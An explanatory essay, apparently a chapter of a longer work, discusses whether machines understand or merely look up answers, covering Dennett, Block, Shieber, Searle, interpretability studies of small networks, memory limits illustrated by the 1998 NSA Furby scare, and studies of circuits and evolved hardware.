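This seems to make everything a believer. A lectern behaves as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put, so attributing beliefs to it doesn't help us predict anything.

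It also seems to make belief depend on the observer, since a being that could predict people from physics alone would not need to attribute beliefs to them. Dennett imagines Martians who can do this. A woman answers the phone, and her replies make clear that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss and a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon pull up with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and the eavesdropper's success would baffle them. Dennett concludes that they have missed a pattern that is really there.

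Dennett allows even a thermostat a few beliefs, though hardly beliefs about heat, since the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank. If it could also see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December and shop around for fuel, it would be much harder to put to any other use, and it would make more sense to say that its states were about the room's temperature. Dennett thinks people differ from thermostats only in degree, though enormously. He adds that a small increase in what a system must handle can make its insides many times more complicated, so only a very well-organised system could behave as flexibly as a person. Even a purely behavioural standard may therefore require a machine to be highly organised inside.

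### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block tried to describe a machine that behaves as if it were intelligent but isn't. He imagines a team of programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour, provided one side's remarks are all sensible. To keep those remarks consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. Each time the judge types again, the machine repeats the search using everything said so far.

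The machine is a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each possible input with a ready-made output. It would reply sensibly to whatever the judge typed, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of the programmers would already have thought of that pun when working out that conversation in advance.

Block compares the machine to a man who holds his own against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know this, his results are no evidence of his ability at chess, and most people would say so without feeling that they had changed the meaning of "good at chess".

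Block rejects the objection that every machine merely displays its programmers' intelligence. He argues that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as a child's is its own even if the parents did a great deal to produce it. Samuel's checkers program was at least not an echo in Block's sense, since Samuel had not thought of its moves in advance. Block also doesn't require a machine to work as people do. He would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked on quite different principles. He claims only that some ways of producing good behaviour, such as looking it up, rule out intelligence.

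### The size of the table

No one could build Block's machine. With 26 letters and a space, the number of strings of 100 characters is

$$27^{100} \approx 10^{143}$$

The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, so each atom would have to store about $10^{63}$ strings. Even at a length of 56 characters, less than a line of print, there are about as many possible strings as atoms.

This overstates the problem, because nearly all the strings are gibberish and the table needs only sensible conversations. Block allows for this by supposing that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words. If an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, that gives $10^{1500}$ conversations. Storing a single reply to each remark would reduce the number only to $10^{750}$, because the judge's 50 sentences would still multiply the possibilities.

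The computer scientist Stuart Shieber turned the size of the table into a defence of Turing's test. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, starts from the fact that English is fairly predictable. Each further character roughly doubles the number of plausible texts, so there are about $2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$, plausible texts of 100 characters. He then estimates how much information the universe could hold if every region of the smallest size that physics allows stored one bit. The answer is about $10^{184}$ bits, which he rounds up to $10^{200}$. A conversation long enough to have more than $10^{200}$ versions would be too much for any table:

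| Bits available | Characters needed to exceed them | Speaking time at 200 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{120}$ (a stricter physical limit) | 400 | 24 seconds |
| $10^{200}$ | 670 | 40 seconds |
| $10^{1200}$ | 4,000 | 4 minutes |

The last row shows that the estimate depends little on the physics, since multiplying the storage by $10^{1000}$ adds only a few minutes. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) also accounted for the time signals need to cross such a huge store, which reduced the limit to about 27 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile and a realistic storage density, the limit would be less than six seconds.

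A judge sees only a few conversations, and a small table could hold those few. Shieber answers this with statistics. If a machine can handle no more than half of all possible conversations, its chance of doing well on at least three-quarters of $k$ randomly chosen ones is less than about $e^{-k/16}$, which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations. A machine that keeps passing can therefore almost certainly handle a large share of the conversations nobody tried, which no physically possible table could do. The machine must compress, which means producing its replies from something vastly smaller than a list of them, much as the handheld's short program replaces an enormous table.

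### Possible in principle

Block had anticipated the objection about size. He replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything. Similarly, if "gold" meant "whatever looks and feels like gold", a perfect imitation would be gold. We can see that this definition is wrong without knowing whether anyone could make the imitation.

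Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle. He proposes a stricter standard, by which a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything without a store that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had pointed out that adding any such condition concedes his argument, because it concerns the machine's insides. Shieber answers that a judge can check the condition from outside, by continuing the conversation past the length that such a store could physically cover.

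I think the two positions are compatible. Block shows that good behaviour and intelligence are different things, and Shieber shows that one particular way of producing good behaviour without intelligence is impossible in the actual universe. Similarly, a symptom is different from the disease that causes it, but a doctor can still rely on the symptom if no other disease in the real world produces it.

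Shieber says his result defeats only Block's argument, and that some other argument against the test might succeed. The result rules out pure memorisation, but compression alone may not be a sign of much intelligence. Block suggested a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. It would only need to do as well as ordinary people, who get bored and change the subject. Real judges also don't choose at random from all possible conversations, so a machine prepared for the common ones would do better than Shieber's calculation suggests.

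Block also described a computer that imitates you by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. It would not need an exponentially large table, but he was inclined to say that it too would lack intelligence. This claim is much harder to accept than the one about the table, because every process in your brain would have a counterpart in the calculation. According to Shieber, Block later said that a similar claim, about a robot that simulates a person's psychology, went too far.

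### Searle's room

Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that even a program that compresses, reasons and learns would understand nothing. His target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. A reader asked whether he ate it would infer that he didn't. Schank's program could give such answers because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

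Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes and tell him which ones to hand out in response to which others. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. The rules make his answers as convincing as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

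The systems reply, as Searle calls it, is that he is only one part of the system. He does the processor's job, and nobody claims that a processor understands Chinese. The whole system, including the rule book and his notes, might understand Chinese even though he does not.

Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. To anyone who insisted that a second system in his head did understand it, he replied that the part of him that understands English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the other part knows only which squiggle follows which. He added that if having inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough, his stomach might count as understanding too.

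His answer assumes that whatever is true of a system inside him must be true of him, which does not hold in general. Suppose he memorised a chess program without realising that its symbols stood for chess moves. He could beat a strong player while sincerely denying that he knew the game. Turing's universal machine is similar, since its own table does not mention the jobs it does. Asking the man therefore will not settle whether the memorised system understands Chinese, though this doesn't prove that it does.

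The example may also mislead us about scale. A network with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word it produces. At one operation per second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years per word. It is hard to have a reliable intuition about what such a process would understand.

A program specifies only how to manipulate symbols, and its rules don't determine what the symbols are about. This is Searle's best argument, and it doesn't depend on what the man in the room would say. Dennett noticed the same ambiguity in his thermostat, but thought that enough connections to the world would remove it. Searle considered a version of that answer, in which the program controls a robot with a camera and arms. He replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and the man inside would not know they came from a camera. People who find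 Dennett's answer convincing tend to think that a symbol means hamburgers simply by being connected to them in the right ways. Searle thought that meaning also required something else, which brains have.

Searle believed that some machines can think, since humans are machines and we think. He argued that brains understand because of their biological causal powers, and that whether other materials could have the same powers is an empirical question. In his view, even a perfect simulation of a Chinese speaker's brain would not understand Chinese if it copied only the pattern of firing neurons. To illustrate this, he imagined a man carrying out that pattern by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes.

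### Two networks that learned a rule

Block and Searle wrote about imaginary machines, but researchers have since looked inside real networks to see whether they store answers or work them out. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the clearest early cases, a small transformer trained to add modulo 113. This is arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

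There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. At first it memorised these, so it got them all right but did badly on the rest, as a lookup table would. After thousands more passes through the same sums, it began to answer the others correctly. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

The researchers worked out what the network was doing by then. It had turned each number $a$ into a position on a circle, given by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. It then combined the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

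$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The network adds two numbers by adding two rotations. A full turn brings you back to the start, just as counting 113 steps does on the clock. The network then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score based on $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is right.

With $k = 1$, an answer that is wrong by one would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to tell apart reliably. The network therefore used five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is wrong by one scores about −2. The network could no longer add when the researchers removed the components for these five values, but it did slightly better than before when they removed everything else.

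A year earlier, in *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) had trained a larger network on about 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. Each game was a list of squares recording random legal moves, and the network learned to predict the next move without being shown a board or the rules. After training, its top choice was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the rate on games with that opening was still only about 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

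To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained small separate networks called probes to read the contents of each square from the network's internal numbers. The probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% when they read an untrained network. A probe might find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the internal numbers mid-game to represent a board with one disc flipped. The predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in 2023 that the board was easier to read than previously thought. The network recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than its colour.

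### Good predictions without the rule

These networks were small, and each had a single task with exact rules. A network can predict very well without finding the rule behind what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict their positions very accurately. The researchers asked whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, by which the force between two bodies falls to a quarter when the distance between them doubles.

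They tested this by training the model further on a few examples of the forces acting on planets, then having it predict other forces. A model that had organised its knowledge of orbits around Newton's law should have needed very few examples. This one did poorly, and when the researchers used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions, the result made no physical sense. The method also has a practical use, because models that did better on such tests adapted better to new tasks that depended on the same underlying rules.

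A lack of data doesn't explain the failure. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, notes that the network was a transformer the size of GPT-2, an early language model, and was trained on 20 billion tokens, the small units into which such data is divided. The paper compares accurate prediction without the law to the work of Kepler, who described the shape of planets' orbits before Newton explained it. Kepler had found regularities in the planets' motion rather than memorising a list of positions, and few people would say he understood nothing about planets. The orbit network may be in a similar position, though it is less clear what regularities it relies on. The result covers only one kind of network trained in one way, so it doesn't show that networks can't learn such laws.

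Language models have shown a different kind of gap, between explaining a concept and using it. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce an example or edit one to fit the concept. When asked to tell examples from non-examples, they made 55% as many errors as they would have by guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

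The researchers named the phenomenon after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who can define a rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise one, so an examiner needs only a few questions. If a model can fail in ways that no student would, answering the same few questions correctly is much weaker evidence that it understands. The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which are far weaker than today's, so its percentages are out of date. The argument about exams still applies to any system whose mistakes differ from ours.

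### What opening a network can settle

Whether a network has memorised its answers or computes them is something that evidence can decide, at least for a narrow task. Before grokking, the addition network was close to Block's table, and afterwards it was not. Anyone who tested it only on its training sums would have seen perfect scores both times. New sums would have revealed the change without any need to look inside, which supports Shieber. Looking inside added the method, and with it a reason to expect correct answers to all 12,769 sums. (Finding out what an unfamiliar network can do from its weights is a much harder problem than explaining how it does a task we already know about.)

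Evidence can also show whether an ability is general or patchy, as long as one specifies the range of tasks. The orbit network was reliable on positions but not on forces. Finding a representation inside a network is not enough, because the network may not use it, as was mostly the case with the hidden grid of words. Block said his machine lacked "richness" of processing but admitted he couldn't define the term. Findings like these begin to give it a meaning, since they show whether a piece of knowledge is used for many purposes or only one.

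Patchy abilities are awkward for Dennett's theory, but he says that when people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. He could likewise say that, beyond a full account of what GPT-4o gets right and wrong about the rhyme, there is no further fact about whether it really understood the rhyme scheme.

No finding of this kind would have changed Searle's mind. He could have calculated the sines and cosines by hand in his room, or updated the Othello board by following rules about meaningless marks, and he would have said that he understood neither addition nor Othello. His opponents would reply that tracking the board and using it to choose moves is part of understanding Othello. The two sides can agree on every number inside the network and still disagree about whether any computation is understanding. Searle said that computation lacks a causal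 power that brains have, but he did not say what that power is or how to test another material for it, so engineers do not yet know what to look for in a device.

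## What do hardware and memory rule out?

The size of a device's memory can be enough to prove that the device will never do a certain task, whatever program it runs. It cannot prove that the device will do a task, or settle whether the device understands.

### Counting states

A device with $n$ bits of memory and no input must halt or begin to repeat itself within $2^n$ steps. Each bit doubles the number of possible states, so the memory has $2^n$ of them. If the device runs for $2^n$ steps without halting, it has passed through a sequence of $2^n + 1$ states, counting the one it started in, so it must have been in some state twice. Because it receives no input, its next state depends only on its present one, and it will repeat the steps between those two visits forever.

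The handheld game has at most $2^{1024}$ memory states, or about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$. (The processor's registers add a few dozen bits, which increases the number but doesn't change the argument.) At a million steps a second, the handheld could run for about $10^{302}$ seconds before it had to repeat a state. The universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old, so the limit is useless for predicting what the handheld will do.

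The handheld's memory is finite, unlike the tape of the machines in the busy beaver contest. Antihydra's number $n$ grows by about half in every round, so writing it down takes about 0.585 more bits each time. The handheld, if programmed to follow Antihydra, would fill its memory after about 1,700 rounds, even if it used every bit for $n$.

### Repeating a message

A device with input never has to repeat itself, because the player can keep doing new things. But its memory limits how much of the past can affect it.

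Suppose someone enters a message of $m$ bits and the device must play it back afterwards. There are $2^m$ possible messages, and when the message ends, the device is in one of $2^n$ states. If $m$ is greater than $n$, there are more messages than states, so at least two messages must leave the device in the same state (the pigeonhole principle). The device will then do the same thing after either message, so it will play back at least one of them incorrectly.

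For example, a device with two bits of memory has only four states, so it can correctly play back at most four of the eight possible three-bit messages. A device whose memory is ten bits too small can correctly play back at most one message in 1,024. The handheld cannot reliably play back a string of 216 letters and spaces, because there are more than $2^{1024}$ such strings.

The proof applies only to arbitrary messages. The handheld could handle a message of a million 1s by storing just the digit and the count. The proof also counts only memory that the input can change. The handheld's program chip could be large enough to hold all of Shakespeare, and the handheld could then recite the plays. But the chip's contents are the same whichever message someone enters, so they can't help distinguish one message from another.

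### Sensors, outputs and speed

A device in a given state will do the same thing in any two situations that produce the same sensor readings. The handheld has no microphone, so it cannot respond to spoken commands unless some component happens to pick up a signal it wasn't designed to detect. Input channels also have a maximum rate. A joystick with nine positions that the program reads 60 times a second can deliver about 190 bits a second. At that rate, filling the handheld's memory would take under six seconds, but entering the text of a novel would take about six hours. Output rates are limited too. The lamp on Turing's wheel can convey at most one bit a second.

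Speed matters when there is a deadline. A processor that runs a million instructions a second can carry out about 16,700 between frames of the game, so any calculation that needs more will be late. At one operation per instruction, the same processor would take more than two days to produce each word from a language model with 100 billion weights, which is slow but not impossible if there is no deadline.

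### The Furby alert

These questions came up in December 1998 at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, over a toy called Furby. The furry, owl-like robot, made by Tiger Electronics, at first spoke only an invented language, Furbish, and gradually began to use English, so people assumed that it learned from what it heard. One NSA employee warned colleagues that the toys "can pick up any spoken language and repeat it", according to PC Gamer's *NSA spies panicked over 'AI' Furbies way back in the late 90s*. HeinOnline's *Fur-bidden Tech* (2024) reports that another had heard that they "contain a writeable chip". On 10 December the agency told its staff not to bring in recording equipment, including toys such as Furbies.

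The Washington Post reported the ban a month later. Roger Shiffman, then the owner of Tiger, replied that Furby had "absolutely no ability to do any recording whatsoever", according to Snopes. The NSA's internal discussion became public only in January 2024, when the agency answered a freedom of information request (404 Media, 2024).

One NSA employee in that discussion asked how much information a sound sample contained and whether the toy erased its samples. The employee then said that asking people to leave their Furbies at home sounded easier than doing a study. Apparently nobody at the agency took a Furby apart, according to Hackaday's *The NSA's Furby Artificial Intelligence Scare* (2024).

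*Interactive toy*, Hampton and Chung's patent for Furby, included 297 microfiche frames of program listing, which is now public. The comments in that listing, Hampton and Schulz (1998), *Interactive Toy*, give 128 bytes of working memory for two chips of the same family as Furby's processor, and the program's own variables and workspace occupy exactly 128 addresses. The rumour about a writeable chip was also true, as the program can store 64 words of 16 bits, another 128 bytes, in an EEPROM, memory that keeps its contents without power. According to a description on TheTVDB, a teardown video shows a chip of that size.

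Telephone-quality speech takes 8,000 bytes a second. Furby's working memory could therefore hold 16 milliseconds of it, and both memories together 32 milliseconds, while a spoken syllable lasts around 200. These figures assume that the program needs no memory for itself, but it was already short of memory. According to a comment, the programmers removed a set of flags for extra games "due to lack of RAM". Furby's version of Simon Says plays sequences of up to 16 steps, each of one of four kinds. Each step needs two bits, so 16 steps fill the four bytes set aside for the sequence and leave no room for a seventeenth.

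### What the microphone settles

Furby's memory was too small to hold more than 16 milliseconds of telephone-quality sound, but this does not prove that Furby could not store words. Speech can take up much less space as text. At one byte per character, 256 bytes would hold about 45 words, and a secret can be shorter than that.

Furby's microphone routine cannot record speech. It times a pulse on a single input pin, compares the result with a fixed threshold, and keeps one bit, for sound or no sound. Four loud noises in a row make Furby rap, but the program can't distinguish a slamming door from someone reading out a code name, because both set the same bit. Another NSA employee worried that the infrared port could store signals from classified wireless systems. The program keeps only four bits of each signal, enough for 16 commands, including a sneeze that makes Furby ill.

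An American Furby's shift from Furbish to English depends on a counter. Every time the toy plays one of its stock responses, the program adds 1, and after 512 responses it moves Furby to the next of four ages. Each age has its own table of 16 responses for each sensor. Furby would reach the last age after 1,536 responses, whatever anyone said to it, in any language. Remarks it makes after about 30 seconds without stimulation also count. All 200 words, half of them English and half Furbish, were in the toy from the start, as the Associated Press reported at the time.

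Owners could still teach Furby something. For each of eight events, such as tilting or feeding, the program stores which of 16 responses is the favourite, with a counter for how strongly to prefer it. Stroking Furby's back twice straight after a response raises the counter. Eight choices among 16 come to 32 bits, so someone could in principle have stored a six-letter message in the toy by stroking it. The program copies 26 bytes to the EEPROM, which hold this training and such things as Furby's age, name, voice, hunger and health.

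The ban was still reasonable. Inspecting a Furby from the factory could not show whether somebody had hidden a tape recorder in another one, and keeping them all out was easier than opening each one. Furby's inventor, David Hampton, told the Computer History Museum why so many people thought the toy learned from them: "people added their own imagination to the toy".

### How much a network can store

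A trained network's memory has a similar limit. If each weight takes 16 bits, a network with a billion weights cannot hold more than 16 billion bits of information about its training data. In practice, networks store much less. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that GPT-type models store about 3.6 bits per weight.

They measured this by training transformers on random sequences of tokens. Random data contains no patterns, so the only way for a network to predict it better than chance is to memorise it. The amount memorised about one token is

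$$\text{bits stored} = \log_2\frac{1}{p_{\text{chance}}} - \log_2\frac{1}{p_{\text{model}}}$$

where $p_{\text{chance}}$ is the probability of guessing the token and $p_{\text{model}}$ is the probability the trained network gives it. With 1,024 possible tokens, for example, a guess is right one time in 1,024, so identifying a token takes 10 bits. If the trained network gives the correct token a probability of 1/4, only 2 more bits are necessary, so its weights hold the other 8. The researchers added this up over the whole dataset and repeated the training with larger and larger datasets. At first the total grew, and then it levelled off. They took that maximum as the network's capacity.

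The amount of information stored in a network with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits. Networks of various shapes stored an average of 3.51 bits per weight when each weight took up 16 bits, and 3.83 when it took up 32. Doubling the space for each weight added only about 9%, which suggests that training leaves most of the available bits unused.

The figure is a measurement, unlike the proof about messages. It shows how much information one training method stored in the weights, and a better method might store more. It also varies with the type of data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per weight for models taught invented facts, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 in small transformers that had to memorise random labels. The only limit that holds for every training method is the number of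 bits in the file.

Even a rough estimate of how much a model can store can rule out that it memorised all of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 3.6 gigabytes. Even compressed to an eighth of its size, the text would be more than 200 times too large to fit. The model may well have memorised particular passages, however.

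None of this limits the number of questions a network can answer correctly, because a short rule can replace a large table of answers. The small network that learned to add modulo 113 had 12,769 possible sums to handle. Storing every answer separately would take about 87,000 bits, but the rule for working them out fits on one line. A table for adding 40-digit numbers would need about $10^{80}$ entries, yet children learn the rule at school. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks memorised until they were full. With still more text, they stored less about individual passages and relied more on general patterns. A network's capacity in bits can therefore rule out that it has memorised a million unrelated telephone numbers, but not that it can multiply.

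### Where the limits loosen

All these arguments assume the device is sealed off except for its ordinary inputs and outputs. If it can store data outside itself and read it back later, its own memory no longer limits how much it can keep. The proof that a frozen language model can imitate a universal machine relied on such outside storage, with ordinary code holding the growing string of symbols. A player with a notebook could do the same for the handheld by copying numbers from the screen and re-entering them with the joystick when the program needed them.

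A network link also lets a device transmit more data than its memory can hold. A device with only Furby's 128 bytes of working memory could pass on an entire conversation if it had a microphone to capture speech and a radio that emptied the memory 63 times a second. It would never hold more than a fragment of a syllable at once. Ruling out eavesdropping therefore requires checking a device's outputs as well as its memory. Furby's outputs were a loudspeaker, a motor and an infrared transmitter with 16 commands.

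Hardware can also do much more than its makers had in mind. In December 2024 EXO Labs, a company that makes software for running AI models on ordinary computers, ran language models on a Windows 98 machine with a 350-megahertz Pentium II processor and 128 megabytes of memory. A model with 260,000 weights, trained on children's stories, produced about 39 tokens a second, and one with 15 million weights produced about one a second. A model with a billion weights took nearly two minutes per token. Its weights could not have fitted in memory, so the computer must have kept reading them from the disk.

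The programmer Maciej Witkowiak got the smallest of these models running on a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, at roughly one token every eight minutes. The weights take up about a megabyte, far more than the machine's own 64 kilobytes of memory, so he used a two-megabyte memory expansion. Whether this is still the 1982 computer depends on whether the expansion counts as a new part or as external storage plugged into a socket the computer always had.

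The smallest model's stories are simple and often make little sense, but the Pentium II computer needed no new parts to write them. Intel released the processor in the same year as Furby, and an engineer who examined such a computer in 1998 could not have ruled out story-writing from its memory or speed. It lacked only a short program and a megabyte of numbers, which nobody then knew how to find.

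## Can one work out what a device does by studying its circuits?

Someone can measure a device's memory and speed without knowing how its parts work together. Tracing every wire and switch should reveal much more. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried to learn how a processor works using neuroscientists' methods for studying brains. They chose a chip that engineers already understood completely so that they could check the results against the right answers, which nobody has for a brain.

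### A processor studied like a brain

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical version ran Atari's home game console. An earlier team had dissolved the casings of real chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon, and worked out how the chip's 3,510 transistors connect. (A transistor is a tiny switch that a voltage turns on or off.) They used this wiring diagram to build a simulation that tracks every wire and can run the original games.

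Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours. The simulation was too slow to play and had no joystick, so they studied ten seconds of each game as it started up.

They knew what a good explanation would look like, because engineering students learn it. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits it needs, such as those that add the numbers in two registers. Then it reads the next instruction. The adding circuit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

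Neuroscientists often learn about a brain region by seeing what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording did the same with each transistor in turn. They disabled it by forcing it to stay on, and counted a game as failing if its first picture never appeared:

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| all three games start | 1,565 |
| one game fails | 186 |
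| two games fail | 200 |
| all three games fail | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors. A transistor is part of some simple circuit, such as an adder. If disabling it stops only one game, probably only that game needed the circuit while starting up. A fourth game might need it too.

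The other methods gave results that looked much like findings about brains:

- An algorithm sorted part of the wiring diagram into several types of transistor, including ones that hold data and ones that reverse a signal. Physically, the chip has only one type.
- Some transistors switched more often when the last dot on the screen had a particular brightness, as some nerve cells respond to particular sights. None of the five that Jonas and Kording show was directly involved in setting the brightness.
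- Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like brain waves. These were by-products of the computation.
- A statistical test of whether activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds results. It missed the influence in the other direction.
- A method that summarises all the transistors' activity in six patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real and important, but knowing about them does not explain how the chip adds.

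### Would better experiments have worked?

Jonas and Kording accept that brains and processors differ greatly, but most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has far fewer parts, they behave predictably, and the experimenters could record and alter every one of them. This weakens the objection that methods that fail on a chip might still work on a brain.

A better objection is that the experiments were poor. Each of the three games uses the processor in many ways at once as it starts up. If the experimenters had made the processor repeat a single addition, disabling transistors might well have revealed the adder. Jonas and Kording agree, but add that researchers can hardly ever get a brain to do just one thing. They also agree that it would have helped to know what to look for. Someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one instead of choosing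 among an enormous number of possible designs. They therefore draw a conclusion about the methods and do not claim that the chip is beyond understanding.

The circuit diagram was complete enough to run commercial games, so the study doesn't show that such a diagram is uninformative. But the methods could not turn it into an explanation of how the chip works, even with as many recordings as anyone could want.

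### What the circuits leave open

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr, with Tomaso Poggio, proposed that we can understand a system at three levels: what problem it solves, what steps and internal representations it uses to solve it, and how its physical parts carry out those steps. In the Atari console, the transistors carry out operations such as adding, comparing and copying bytes. The program on the game cartridge orders these operations so that they move the aliens and keep the score. The problem the system solves is providing a playable game of Space Invaders.

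An engineer who understood every transistor would know which operations the processor can perform, but not which task the console performs. The program determines the task, and the 3,510 transistors and their connections are the same in all three games.

An engineer who found the part of the circuit that fetches and decodes instructions would know that the chip follows a stored program, and could list every instruction it accepts. That is good evidence that the chip could do other jobs if someone supplied a different program and enough memory.

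A circuit with no stored program is easier to judge. A one-bit adder has two inputs, so there are only four cases, and tracing the gates gives the output in each. The wiring determines the task in such a device, provided the circuit diagram includes everything that affects the output.

### A circuit that nobody designed

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that its diagram did not fully capture. Thompson built it on a chip of 4,096 identical cells, whose functions and connections software can change. Each cell can combine signals from its four neighbours and pass on the result. The circuit was confined to a corner of 10 by 10 cells, and configuring that corner takes 1,800 bits.

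The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy for a circuit with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell reacts in under five billionths of a second, and a single cycle of even the faster tone lasts at least 20,000 times as long.

Instead of designing the circuit, he let a computer search for it:

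1. The computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones.
3. It kept the best string and made 49 new ones by combining high-scoring strings and changing a few bits at random.
4. It repeated the last two steps for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

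The best circuit in the first generation produced 5 volts whatever the input. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect to Thompson on an oscilloscope.

He then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every path that led to the output and ruled out about half of the cells. Next he fixed as many cells as possible at a constant value without affecting the behaviour. This left 32 cells, including some he had already ruled out. Those cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing one of them made the circuit worse, in one case severely. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects.

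The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon. When Thompson loaded the best string into another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although the circuit diagram was identical. Heating the chip with a light bulb, or cooling it by opening the laboratory windows, shifted the frequencies at which the output changed. He later simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither version worked.

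### The evolved radio

A similar search produced a circuit with an input that nobody had given it. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator (a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own) from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, coming within 1% of the target of 25,000 cycles a second.

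Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. To get the search started, Layzell had rewarded any strong output, even noise, and these circuits apparently produced it by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the signals were steady enough to pass for oscillation during the two-millisecond measurement period. Many of these circuits produced a higher output voltage when someone brought a hand close to them.

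In one earlier experiment, a circuit worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed to earth through the oscilloscope. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

These examples weaken the argument that a device can't respond to something it has no sensor for. A diagram of the evolved radio would show transistors and switches but no receiver. But both circuits came from searches that judged only the output and put no limits on how a circuit produced it. Thompson points out that human designers usually divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts can affect each other, because otherwise they could not work out what the circuit would do. The 6502's designers worked this way, and a simulation built from its wiring alone runs Donkey Kong. A diagram is therefore much better evidence about a conventional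 chip than about an evolved one.

### Is a rock running a program?

Some philosophers argue that even a complete physical description of an object does not settle which program it is running. Hilary Putnam claimed in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite-state machine, a device with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

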